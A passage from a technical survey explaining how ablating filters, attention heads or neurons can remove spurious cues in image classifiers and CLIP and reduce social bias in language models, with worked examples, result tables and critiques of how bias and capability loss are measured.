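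COAR-Edit, the editing procedure that Shah and colleagues built on these attributions, compares two small sets of images. The target set T contains images on which the network should improve, such as waterbirds on land. The reference set R contains images on which it should stay the same. For every component, the procedure computes the mean μ and the variance σ² of its attributions over each set, and combines them into the statistic from a two-sample t-test:

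τ(i) = ( μᵢ(T) − μᵢ(R) ) / √( σᵢ²(T)/|T| + σᵢ²(R)/|R| )

It then ablates the k components with the most negative values. The statistic measures how consistently a component has a worse effect on the target images than on the reference images, which differs slightly from how much harm it does. Three invented filters, scored on ten images in each set, illustrate the difference (SD is the standard deviation).

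| Filter | Target mean | Target SD | Reference mean | Reference SD | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −4.5 |
| B | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −5.6 |

On average, filter B harms the target images twice as much as filter A, but it ranks below A because its effect varies so much from image to image. Filter C has the most negative statistic, even though it helps both sets. Ablating it would lower the margin by 0.3 on the target images and by 0.8 on the reference images. The ranking alone therefore doesn't prevent harm to the reference images, and the choice of k matters a lot. Shah and colleagues chose k for Waterbirds and for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, by tracking worst-group accuracy on a validation set.

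### What COAR-Edit achieved

The table shows four edits that target a misleading cue. None of them involved any retraining.

| Cue | Network | Components ablated | Accuracy where the cue misleads | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background (Waterbirds) | ResNet-50 | 210 of 22,720 | 64% to 83% | Average did not fall |
| Gender (CelebA) | ResNet-50 | 26 of 22,720 | 47% to 85% | Test accuracy fell by 5% |
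| Planted blue square | ResNet-18 | 25, about 1% | 37% to 84% | Changed by at most 1% |
| Misleading written text | CLIP ViT-B | 300 of 82,944 | 51% to 89% | Unaffected |

The Waterbirds edit brings an ordinarily trained network close to the 84.6% that Sagawa and colleagues got from Group DRO with the same type of network. The edit has no training steps and needed attributions for a few dozen training images at most, but it still takes a lot of computation. Scoring each image takes 100,000 runs, so scoring 20 takes two million, about as many as 400 passes through the whole Waterbirds training set.

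In the CelebA task, the network decides whether a person has blond hair. Few blond people in the training photographs are men, so the network uses gender as a cue and does worst on blond men. Ablating 26 filters raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 84% to 90%, but accuracy over all test images, originally 96%, fell by 5%. Blond men are rare, so the group average can rise while overall accuracy falls. The edit made the network more accurate on a small group and less accurate on some larger one, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how the network is used.

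The planted cue is an example of a backdoor, a trigger that an attacker hides in the training data. The researchers added a small blue square to half of the airplane pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The trained network then tended to classify anything with a blue square as an airplane. To find the filters responsible, they gave COAR-Edit ten images with the square as targets and the same ten without it as references. These pairs are ideal because they differ only in the square.

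Pairs of images with and without the square also allow a direct test of whether the network's answer still depends on the cue. The correlation between its outputs on the two versions rose from 0.41 before the edit to 0.92 after it, which is better evidence of removal than a rise in accuracy. However, accuracy with the square was 84% after the edit, still below the original 89% without it.

The text edit addresses a known weakness of CLIP, which may classify a household object as a taxi if someone sticks the word "taxi" on it. Here a component is a single row of a weight matrix. Shah and colleagues chose the rows using computer-generated text, but the edit also worked on photographs of real written labels, raising accuracy from 54% to 86%. They measured only how accurately CLIP classified the objects, so they would not have noticed if it had become worse at reading.

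The edits removed between 0.1% and about 1% of the components, which supports the premise that a cue acts through few of them. Two further experiments suggest some caution. Ablating eight filters reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20%, with no visible effect on the other classes. Ablating three filters corrected the prediction for a single photograph of a ballpoint pen, which the network had misclassified as a keyboard. The same method could correct every mistake in the ImageNet validation set, one at a time, with a median reduction in accuracy of 0.2%.

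If ablating a handful of filters can reverse almost any single answer, then reversing an answer shows little about how the network stores a cue. The Waterbirds result is more informative because the gain carried over to new images. Shah and colleagues compared how well COAR and leave-one-out predict the effects of ablations, but they didn't report how well edits would work if the filters were chosen by leave-one-out scores or at random.

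### Locate-Then-Correct

Locate-Then-Correct, which Yeo and colleagues designed for CLIP, avoids repeated ablation by using the direct contributions of CLIP's attention heads. It finds the harmful heads by comparing the model's incorrect predictions with its correct ones.

The comparison uses only the groups in which the cue points to the wrong class, which on Waterbirds are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. CLIP presumably classifies these images correctly when the heads that recognise the bird affect the prediction more than the heads that respond to the background, and incorrectly when the background heads have the larger effect.

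For each image, the method computes how much each head contributes to the choice between the two classes, which is c · (w − l) for a waterbird, and picks the head with the largest contribution. A head's score on a set of images is the share of those images for which it was picked. A head counts as spurious if its score is higher on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones by more than a threshold, and as a class head if its score is lower by more than that threshold. The threshold is one divided by the number of heads picked at least once. With ten such heads it is 10 points, so a head that scores 50% on misclassified images and 15% on correctly classified ones is spurious, while a head that scores 10% and 45% is a class head.

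Restricting the comparison to the misleading groups can matter a lot. When Yeo and colleagues compared mistakes with successes over all images in ViT-B, the method mixed up spurious and class heads, and worst-group accuracy after the edit was 15%, compared with 73.3% under the restricted comparison. In ViT-H the two results differed by only two points, and in ViT-L they were the same because the method selected the same heads.

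The correction has two parts. Locate-Then-Correct mean-ablates the direct contributions of the spurious heads and strengthens those of the class heads. Yeo and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a language model, for visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds. They encoded the answers with CLIP and took the difference between the two text vectors to get a direction u. Each class head's output c then becomes

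c + u (c · u) / (u · u)

which doubles the part of c that lies along u. The method repeats this for each difference on GPT-4o's list. Strengthening isn't ablation at all, so its share of the gain tells us nothing about whether switching off heads works.

### How much of the gain comes from ablation

Yeo and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Waterbirds. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

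| Edit | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Ablation only | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Strengthening only | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| Both | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |
| TextSpan | 62.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |

Ablating the spurious heads alone gained between 7 and 13 points, and strengthening the class heads alone gained between 18 and 28. Once the class heads had been strengthened, ablating the spurious heads added 6.0 points in ViT-B, but only 1.7 in ViT-L and 1.6 in ViT-H. Most of the combined improvement therefore comes from strengthening the class heads.

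The comparison with TextSpan is also closer than the headline result suggests. Ablating the heads that Locate-Then-Correct selects works about as well as TextSpan in ViT-B, slightly better in ViT-H, and 10 points worse in ViT-L, where the automatic method selected only one spurious head, which may be too few. Locate-Then-Correct's advantage over TextSpan is that nobody has to read descriptions, rather than that it chooses better heads to remove.

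The control with random heads doesn't isolate the effect of ablation, because it applies both parts of the correction to those heads. It leaves every model worse than before, but strengthening the wrong heads could do most of that damage. Gandelsman and colleagues found that ablating random heads raised worst-group accuracy in two of their three models. A layer-matched random control for ablation alone would have been a more useful test.

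### Gender and occupation

The gender experiments use GenderBias-VL, which contains computer-generated images of men and women at work in each of 177 occupations. Yeo and colleagues used 25 occupations to select the heads and tested the edit on the other 152. For each occupation, they measured the difference in accuracy between images of men and images of women. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, for the ten occupations with the largest differences in the unedited model.

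| Edit | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 54.7 | 67.7 |
| Ablation only | 43.9 | 43.7 | 59.5 |
| Strengthening only | 18.2 | 24.8 | 30.3 |
| Both | 10.0 | 18.0 | 27.4 |
| Both, on random heads | 30.5 | 35.3 | 33.4 |
| TextSpan | 42.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 |

The full method cut the difference by more than half in every model. Across all occupations, the difference fell less, from 16.3 to 9.4 points in ViT-B, from 12.9 to 9.8 in ViT-L and from 15.2 to 10.1 in ViT-H. Ablation alone again did about as well as TextSpan.

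Ablating some randomly chosen heads and strengthening others reduced the difference more than ablating the heads that supposedly carry gender. One likely reason is that the ten occupations were selected because their differences were extreme in the unedited model, so almost any disturbance would make them less extreme. The edited models may also have got worse at recognising the favoured gender.

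A retrieval test isolates the effect of ablation better because it has no classes to strengthen. The researchers ablated only the heads they had already selected on the occupation images. They then searched FairFace, a collection of portraits, with prompts such as "a photo of an evil person", and measured how far the top 1,000 results departed from an equal number of men and women. The skew fell from 31.3 to 16.8 in ViT-B, from 30.1 to 26.2 in ViT-L and from 13.3 to 12.0 in ViT-H. If the measure uses natural logarithms, the drop in ViT-B is roughly equivalent to one gender's majority shrinking from 68% to 59%. TextSpan gave identical results in ViT-B and ViT-L. The heads evidently carry gender information in other images too, but removing them leaves much of the skew.

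### CounterAnimal

Waterbirds images are collages, and a method that works on them may not work on real photographs. CounterAnimal covers 45 kinds of animal and divides the photographs into an easy set, which shows animals in their usual surroundings, and a hard set, which shows them elsewhere, such as a polar bear on grass. Yeo and colleagues reused the spurious heads they had found on Waterbirds. These are accuracies on the hard set, in per cent:

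| Edit | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 66.1 | 72.7 |
| TextSpan | 52.6 | 62.5 | 71.4 |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 55.2 | 66.3 | 73.8 |

TextSpan's edit lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 points on the photographs with misleading backgrounds. Accuracy should have risen if the ablated heads had encoded only the background. The heads probably also help to tell animals apart, which matters more here because CLIP has to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of two.

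Locate-Then-Correct raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.1 points. That gain includes the effect of the strengthening step, for which the researchers used the easy photographs to find which classes CLIP confuses, so ablation itself might have contributed nothing or even lowered accuracy. The researchers also report the gap in accuracy between easy and hard photographs, but in each model the gap and the hard-set accuracy add up to nearly the same total for every method. They seem to have measured the gap from the unedited model's accuracy on easy photographs, so we can't tell from these figures whether any edit made CLIP worse at recognising animals in their usual habitat.

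### Background heads and association heads

To examine what the selected heads do, Yeo and colleagues changed the question on Waterbirds from "which bird?" to "which background?" and looked for the head that contributed most to correct answers. In ViT-B, that head was in the last layer. Their method had identified a different head, in the layer before, as the source of mistakes about birds.

The researchers then ablated each head and measured how well CLIP could still name the background. Ablating the background head caused a much steeper drop than ablating the head blamed for mistakes. Ablating the head blamed for mistakes also caused only a small drop when CLIP had to name the bird and the background together, as in "a photo of a landbird on ocean". They conclude that this head encodes the association between background and bird, while the background head encodes the background itself.

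The arithmetic of CLIP's final sum makes this plausible. Suppose that on a water background the background head adds 2.0 to the score for "water" over "land" but only 0.2 to the score for "waterbird" over "landbird", while the association head adds 0.4 to the first score and 1.5 to the second.

| Head ablated | Background evidence left | Background's effect on the bird answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 1.7 |
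| Background head | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Association head | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Ablating the background head would destroy most of the model's information about the scene and barely reduce its errors in classifying birds. Ablating the association head greatly reduces those errors and does less damage, because it removes only the scene's influence on the bird prediction and leaves the scene information in the final representation.

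A ranking by what heads represent would have trouble telling the association head from the background head. TextSpan's descriptions of the association head in ViT-B include "Tranquil boating on a lake" and "Secluded beach cove", and those of the background head include the Namib Desert and the Alaskan mountains. A person reading both lists would label both heads as location and ablate both. Yeo and colleagues measured which words in an image's caption each head responded to, and found that the background head favoured words for habitats, while the association head also gave weight to words for birds.

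In ViT-L, TextSpan describes the association head mainly in terms of animals, including dogs, soaring birds and swimming fish. Ablating it could remove some ability to recognise birds, which might help explain why ablation alone gained so little in that model. The separation also failed to appear for gender, where the head blamed for mistakes about occupations was the same one that encodes gender. Yeo and colleagues suggest this is because a background takes up more of the picture than a person's gender does. Removing the influence of gender in these models also removes knowledge of gender, so ablating only the association isn't possible for every cue.

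### Comparison with methods that train

Yeo and colleagues also ran several methods that train a small classifier or adapter on top of CLIP. Just Train Twice (JTT) normally trains a network once, collects the examples it gets wrong, and trains again with many extra copies of them. Here the researchers skipped the first round and used CLIP to predict which images belonged to the misleading groups. The contrastive adapter is a two-layer network that learns to bring the representations of images from the same class closer together. The table gives each method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in per cent, and the labels it uses to choose heads or to train.

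| Method | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 | None |
| TextSpan | 62.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 | None, but a person labels the heads |
| Locate-Then-Correct, predicted groups | 61.8 | 75.5 | 73.7 | Classes |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 | Classes and groups |
| Ordinary training | 35.2 | 62.5 | 56.2 | Classes |
| Just Train Twice | 72.3 | 81.6 | 85.7 | Classes |
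| Contrastive adapter | 83.2 | 83.7 | 87.5 | Classes |
| Just Train Twice, then Locate-Then-Correct | 86.4 | 89.6 | 89.1 | Classes |

For the trained methods, the researchers also assumed true group labels on a validation set, so these methods' label requirements are closer to Locate-Then-Correct's than one might expect. Locate-Then-Correct needs the groups to find the misleading images, and CLIP's own guesses about the background can replace true labels only where they are good enough. Those guesses worked in the two larger models but lowered ViT-B's score by 11.5 points. Yeo and colleagues used only 240 images from the misleading groups, and for some model sizes fewer than 50 were enough to find the best heads.

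Ordinary training made ViT-B worse than leaving it unchanged, presumably because the classifier learned the correlation between bird and background in the training images. The contrastive adapter, which is designed to counter this cue, did much better. It beat Locate-Then-Correct by 9.9 points on ViT-B, 9.1 on ViT-L and 16.2 on ViT-H, even though Locate-Then-Correct combines ablation with strengthening. Ablation alone trails the adapter by even more.

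The best results came from combining training with an edit. Applying Locate-Then-Correct after Just Train Twice added 14.1 points in ViT-B, 8.0 in ViT-L and 3.4 in ViT-H. So the edit can correct something that training doesn't, although the experiment doesn't separate the effects of ablation and strengthening.

COAR-Edit's 83% on Waterbirds needs a different comparison because the method edits a ResNet-50 trained on the task. *A²* (2026) lists 72.6% for ordinary training of a ResNet-50 and 91.4% for Group DRO, well above the Group DRO figure that Sagawa and colleagues first reported. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) raised a baseline of 70.8% to 92.5% by training on images with newly generated backgrounds. COAR-Edit's gain of 19 points is similar to the gains of these methods, but it started from a weaker network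 and finished 8 to 10 points lower. Shah and colleagues also found its gain similar to those of earlier methods.

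## Pruning attention heads and neurons to reduce social bias in language models

Every Waterbirds image has a right answer, so damage to a model usually lowers its accuracy. Language models often write free text, which has no right answer, so ranking their components requires a separate measure of social bias. Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model describes or treats people from different groups. Most measures of it give an excellent score to a model that writes nonsense about everyone. Ablation can easily produce such a model, so a lower bias score means little without a test of general ability.

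### Measures of social bias

Some measures compare sentences that fit a stereotype with sentences that contradict it. WinoBias tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to, and measures bias as the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of sentence. For example, if a doctor tells a nurse that "she" will perform the surgery, "she" is the doctor, and a model that picks the nurse is probably relying on gender. WinoBias covers only occupations and has about 3,000 examples. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023) say in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers* that this is too few for firm conclusions.

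StereoSet covers more kinds of bias. Each item has a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless version. In an example from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, girls are more "soft", more "determined" or more "fish" than boys. The stereotype score is the percentage of items for which the model finds the stereotyped version more probable than the anti-stereotyped one, so the ideal is 50. The language modelling score is the percentage for which it prefers a meaningful version to the meaningless one, and here the ideal is 100. A third score combines them:

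combined score = language modelling score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

A model that guesses at random gets a perfect stereotype score of 50, but its combined score is also only about 50. A model with strong stereotypes can also get a stereotype score of 50, if it has equally many preferences in the opposite direction. Zayed and colleagues add that many sentences in such collections are ungrammatical, illogical or irrelevant.

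The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) uses the model's vectors instead of its answers. It takes two sets of sentences about groups, X and Y (say, men and women), and two about attributes, A and B (say, careers and family). For each sentence in X or Y, s is its average cosine similarity to A minus its average similarity to B. The score is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

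and zero means no association. But an association between vectors may never affect what the model writes, and Zayed and colleagues cite evidence that such scores don't consistently match the bias a model shows on a task.

A further approach lets the model write and has a second model judge the result. Zayed and colleagues used prompts from HolisticBias, a collection of 566,000 short texts such as "I love being Jewish." The language model continues each prompt, and a classifier scores the continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1. If T(g) is the average toxicity for subgroup g, and T the average of these values, then

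bias = sum over subgroups g of | T(g) − T |

Two subgroups with toxicity of 0.6 and 0.8 give a bias of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Halving the toxicity of every continuation would halve this number, so an edit can lower the score just by making the model less toxic overall. The toxicity classifier may also be biased. The subgroups used for "gender bias" are binary, cisgender, non-binary, queer and transgender people, so the score doesn't measure how the model treats women compared with men.

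The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) asks questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer. For instance, a gay man and a straight man are both at the doctor's, and the model has to choose which of them has AIDS. The right answer is "unknown". The score that Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, used is

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2p − 1)

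where p is the share of stereotyped answers among all answers other than "unknown". If a model answers "unknown" 40% of the time and picks the stereotyped person in 80% of the remaining cases, its bias is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A model that answers at random scores zero.

### Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning

The method of Zayed and colleagues, Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning (FASP), gives every attention head two leave-one-out scores. One is the head's effect on bias, measured with judged completions. The other is its effect on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. For a text of n tokens,

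perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × sum of log P(token | preceding tokens) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The method has four steps:

1. Compute both scores for every head.
2. Rank the heads by how much their removal raises perplexity, and protect the top share γ.
3. Rank the unprotected heads by how much their removal lowers bias.
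4. Ablate heads from the top of this second ranking until a share α of all the model's heads is gone.

Suppose removing head A lowers bias by 0.05 and raises perplexity by 6, while removing head B lowers bias by 0.03 and raises perplexity by 0.1. A ranking by bias alone would put A first for removal, but FASP would probably keep A and remove B.

Zayed and colleagues tested six models. Gender bias fell by 19% in DistilGPT-2, 19.5% in GPT-2, 39.5% and 34.7% in two sizes of GPT-Neo, 23% in GPT-J and 8% in Llama 2. They showed perplexity only in plots, but Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Pruning*, later ran FASP on the same models and reported exact values. For each model they tried pruning rates from 2% to 20% and kept the rate with the lowest bias.

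| Model | Parameters | Heads pruned | Gender bias | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 88 million | 20% | 0.428 → 0.310 | 65.3 → 78.2 |
| GPT-2 | 137 million | 20% | 0.402 → 0.270 | 43.6 → 58.1 |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 10% | 0.399 → 0.221 | 35.6 → 47.2 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 16% | 0.435 → 0.339 | 17.4 → 19.4 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 18% | 0.446 → 0.288 | 11.7 → 13.2 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 6% | 0.400 → 0.342 | 6.8 → 6.8 |

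Pruning made perplexity much worse in the small models, by as much as a third in GPT-2. Perplexity did not worsen in Llama 2, but bias fell by only about 15%.

Protecting 30% of the heads gave the best compromise between bias and perplexity in five of the six models, while for the larger GPT-Neo the best share was 60%. Zayed and colleagues infer that roughly 30% of the heads are crucial for language modelling, but for GPT-J and Llama 2 that was the smallest share they tried, so a smaller one might have worked as well. Some protection was clearly necessary, because pruning by bias alone, though it usually lowered bias the most, often raised perplexity beyond acceptable levels and made some of GPT-2's text incoherent.

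The heads that most influenced different biases overlapped somewhat. GPT-2 has 144 heads, and Zayed and colleagues listed the most influential 20% for each of five biases. One head was on all five lists and another was on four. If the lists were independent, the expected number of heads on all five would be about 0.05. In the three smallest models, the heads' scores for gender, race, nationality and sexual orientation were positively correlated, while their scores for religion were less strongly correlated with the others. Pruning for gender bias also reduced bias on race, nationality and sexual orientation, but it slightly increased religious bias in DistilGPT-2. Some heads may contribute to social bias in general, or they may make the model's text more toxic, which would raise all these bias scores.

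### Evidence that bias is spread over many heads

Joniak and Aizawa (2022), in *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them*, concluded that no small set of heads holds gender bias. They studied BERT, a model from 2018 that also has 144 heads. Instead of ablating heads one at a time, they let an optimiser choose what to remove, using a technique called movement pruning. It divides each weight matrix W into blocks, gives each block a trainable score S, and runs the network with

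W′ = W × 1 if σ(S) > τ, and W × 0 otherwise

for each block, where σ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1 and τ is a threshold. The researchers froze the weights and trained only the scores, so the result is the original network with pieces missing. The training objective pushed the vectors of words like "man" and "woman" towards being perpendicular to those of words like "doctor" and "nurse". A second term kept the vectors close to their original values.

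They tried removing square blocks of weights, 32, 64 or 128 on a side, and whole attention heads. The table shows the range across their runs. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks. In one of them, CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and guessing scores about zero.

| Removed | Stereotype score | GLUE average | CoLA | Heads gone entirely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.8 | 79.3 | 58.6 | 0 |
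| Square blocks | 49.1 to 56.0 | 62.2 to 68.3 | 0 to 15.5 | 0 to 8 |
| Whole heads | 56.0 to 58.7 | 71.3 to 74.3 | 26.9 to 44.6 | 58 to 93 |

Joniak and Aizawa inferred that bias is distributed because square-block pruning removed so few whole heads. That inference is weak, since the optimiser could remove the harmful part of a head and leave the rest. The whole-head runs seem to provide stronger evidence, because the optimiser removed 40% to 65% of all heads and the stereotype score still moved only about a third to a half of the way to 50.

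Scores fell much more on CoLA than on most other tasks. Accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive, for example, fell from 93% to no lower than 84%. Joniak and Aizawa suggest that BERT's grammatical ability was weak to begin with and that removing weights easily damages it. When they repeated the experiment with the smallest blocks and let the remaining weights change, the GLUE average rose by 6 to 12 points, and CoLA recovered more than the other tasks.

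In one run, the measures of bias disagreed sharply. The model's stereotype score fell from 62.8 to 51.9, which is nearly ideal, but two of its three SEAT scores rose, from 0.22 to 0.95 and from 0.63 to 0.92, so its vectors associated gender with the tested attributes more strongly than before. Its CoLA score was zero, so the stereotype score may have improved because the model had partly lost the ability to tell sentences apart.

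The same problem affects the study's other main finding, that better-performing models are more biased. The study compared pruned versions of a single network, and damage of any kind tends to push the stereotype score towards 50, so the finding isn't evidence that more capable models are more biased in general. The trade-off between bias and performance also isn't fixed. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT's weights on the same objective without pruning, one version reached a stereotype score of 53.5 with a GLUE average of 74.7, better on both counts than any version with whole heads removed.

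### Searching over sets of heads

Like any leave-one-out method, FASP can miss two heads that carry the same stereotype, because removing just one of them makes no difference. Dasu and colleagues therefore search over sets of heads. Llama 2 has 1,024 heads, which gives 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets, and measuring the effect of one set takes about 13 minutes.

To make the search feasible, they train two small neural networks, one to predict the language model's bias and the other to predict its perplexity, based on which heads are ablated. For training data, they ablate tens of thousands of random sets of heads and measure both quantities each time. COAR also learns from random ablations, but it fits a linear model, whereas these surrogate networks can represent interactions between heads. For Llama 2, a prediction takes about a third of a millisecond.

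The search itself uses simulated annealing, a standard method for problems with too many combinations to try:

1. Start with a random set of heads to ablate.
2. Add one head to the set or take one out, at random.
3. Compute the cost, ε × predicted bias + (1 − ε) × predicted perplexity, with both quantities scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
4. Keep the change if the cost falls. If the cost rises by Δ, keep the change with probability exp(−Δ/T).
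5. Lower the "temperature" T a little and return to step 2. After three hours, take the best set found.

Accepting some bad changes lets the search escape from a mediocre set that no single change would improve. If Δ is 0.1, the probability of acceptance is 37% at a temperature of 0.1 and less than 1% at 0.02, so the search explores widely at first and rarely accepts bad changes later. Dasu and colleagues then ablated the chosen heads in the real language model and measured the outcome. For comparison, they also pruned up to 20% of the heads at random and reported the best result.

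| Model | Bias, Attention Pruning | Perplexity, Attention Pruning | Bias, random | Perplexity, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.288 | 74.9 | 0.333 | 100.7 |
| GPT-2 | 0.255 | 52.1 | 0.292 | 56.3 |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 0.241 | 41.9 | 0.168 | 54 million |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 0.285 | 18.5 | 0.406 | 17.4 |
| GPT-J | 0.264 | 13.2 | 0.379 | 14.6 |
| Llama 2 | 0.316 | 7.2 | 0.377 | 9.5 |

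Attention Pruning reduced gender bias by 21% in Llama 2 and by 33% to 41% in the other models, while perplexity rose by 6% to 20%. It beat FASP on both measures in four models, although in GPT-2 the difference in bias was smaller than the variation between random seeds. In Llama 2, it had lower bias than FASP but higher perplexity.

In GPT-2, pruning random heads reduced bias nearly as much as FASP did, with slightly lower perplexity, so FASP's ranking contributed little there. In GPT-J and Llama 2, random pruning reduced bias by only 15% and 6% and raised perplexity more than FASP did, so the choice of heads mattered. The lowest bias in the table, 0.168, comes from a GPT-Neo model with a perplexity of 54 million, which must be producing gibberish. None of the random draws took the same number of heads from each layer as FASP did.

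Dasu and colleagues also checked four biases that they hadn't targeted in the search, and all four fell in all six models. In Llama 2, bias fell from 0.458 to 0.385 for race, from 0.252 to 0.217 for nationality, from 0.612 to 0.490 for sexual orientation and from 0.057 to 0.033 for age. This is reassuring, because an edit against one bias could have made others worse. But one would also expect such a uniform drop if the edit made the text less toxic overall, and the researchers didn't report average toxicity. They also left out religion, the one bias that had behaved differently under FASP.

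The search is far from cheap. Collecting 27,000 samples and training the surrogate networks took about 1,900 GPU hours.

### Suppressing neurons

A neuron is a much smaller target than a head, so removing one might do less collateral damage. Liu and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible for a gap between two groups. They gave the model prompts such as "The gender of this lonely person is", followed by a blank, and compared the probabilities of two answers, d₁ and d₂. A neuron's score, which they call its integrated gap gradient, is

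score = a × average over k = 1, …, m of the gradient of | P(d₁) − P(d₂) | at activation (k/m) × a

where a is the neuron's normal activation and m is 20. In words, one raises the neuron from zero to its normal level in 20 steps and adds up its effect on the gap. This is more accurate than the single gradient used to approximate leave-one-out scores. If the gap grows with the square of the activation, the 20-step version is only 5% too high instead of 100%.

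They then zeroed every neuron whose score was at least a fifth of the highest. They used BERT and RoBERTa, which are both small, old models, and FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on text written to counter stereotypes.

| Model | Stereotype score | Language modelling score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.9 → 52.8 | 87.3 → 86.6 |
| RoBERTa | 62.5 → 57.4 | 91.7 → 91.4 |
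| FairBERTa | 58.6 → 53.4 | 91.9 → 91.1 |

When Liu and colleagues instead removed the neurons that helped the model produce either answer, RoBERTa's stereotype score fell further, to 53.8, but its language modelling score dropped to 30.6, meaning that it preferred the meaningless sentence more often than not. The gap matters because neurons that help the model mention a group at all are evidently the wrong ones to remove.

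Few neurons were involved, on average about one for gender and 15 for ethnicity in BERT. A comparison with random neurons supports the ranking. For one set of gender prompts in FairBERTa, zeroing the selected neurons shrank the gap by 23%, leaving most of it in place, and doubling their activation widened it by 29%. The same changes to an equal number of random neurons had little effect. The selected neurons barely overlapped between different pairs of groups or different kinds of adjective, which fits poorly with the idea of a few general bias neurons.

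The direction of a neuron's effect also matters. *Fairness Pruning* (Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López, 2026) ranked neurons by how much their activation changed when a prompt mentioned a different group, ignoring the sign of the change. Suppose one neuron widens the gap between two groups by 0.3 and another narrows it by 0.2. Both react to the group and may rank high, but zeroing the second makes the bias worse. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, the edits reduced bias in some cases and increased it in others, so they were not a reliable remedy, although removing at most 40 neurons from Llama-3.2-1B preserved an average of 99.5% of its general ability. In *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026), suppressing biased neurons reduced stereotyped continuations and preserved performance on software-engineering tasks, which test only a narrow range of what a model can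 do.

### Neurons in models of seven to eight billion parameters

The largest model used to test FASP and Attention Pruning is Llama 2, from 2023, with 7 billion parameters. Two studies have tested neuron suppression on somewhat newer models with up to 8 billion parameters, and one of the studies also pruned heads.

Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct what to offer a seller for a product such as a car or a piano, and varied only the seller's name. The model suggested lower prices when the seller had a name common among Black Americans. They measured this gap as the difference in mean price divided by the pooled standard deviation, so zero would mean equal average prices. They ranked components separately for Black and white names, then zeroed those that ranked near the top for Black names but not for white names. The table shows how the result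 depended on the prompts used to choose the components.

| Prompts used to choose components | Neurons | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The test prompt itself | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| The same question about other products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Questions about services, activities and finance | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Pruning neurons removed nearly all of the bias when Ma and colleagues chose the neurons using the test prompt itself, but only 37% when they chose them using other topics. Pruning heads chosen using other topics removed almost none of it. They conclude that racial bias is partly specific to its context, which would make a single, general edit impossible. But for the last two rows, they kept only components selected for all nine prompts, so those edits removed fewer components, and a smaller edit would have a weaker effect even if the bias were general.

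The advantage of pruning neurons over pruning heads is also hard to interpret, because the two rankings used different scores. A head's score was the maximum attention it paid to the name, and a neuron's was its activation multiplied by its outgoing weights. To check whether the model could still answer sensibly, the researchers counted how many answers were plausible numbers, and at least 98% were. Pruning therefore rarely produced gibberish, but it may still have removed other knowledge.

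Gamboa and colleagues used integrated gap gradients to choose 500 neurons, about 0.1% of the total, in each of three recent models and set them to zero. They measured bias with BBQ in English, Chinese, German and Filipino, and general knowledge with multiple-choice questions in the same languages.

| Model | BBQ bias | Knowledge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 → 0.07 | 53.5% → 43.2% |
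| Olmo-3-7B | 0.39 → 0.29 | 41.0% → 39.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 → 0.47 | 57.1% → 52.7% |

The edit cut Llama's bias by 85%, but Llama also lost more than a third of its accuracy margin over chance on four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%. Part of the fall in bias may come from this damage, since random answers have a BBQ bias of zero. In Olmo and Gemma, the edit did less damage but removed only about a quarter of the bias.

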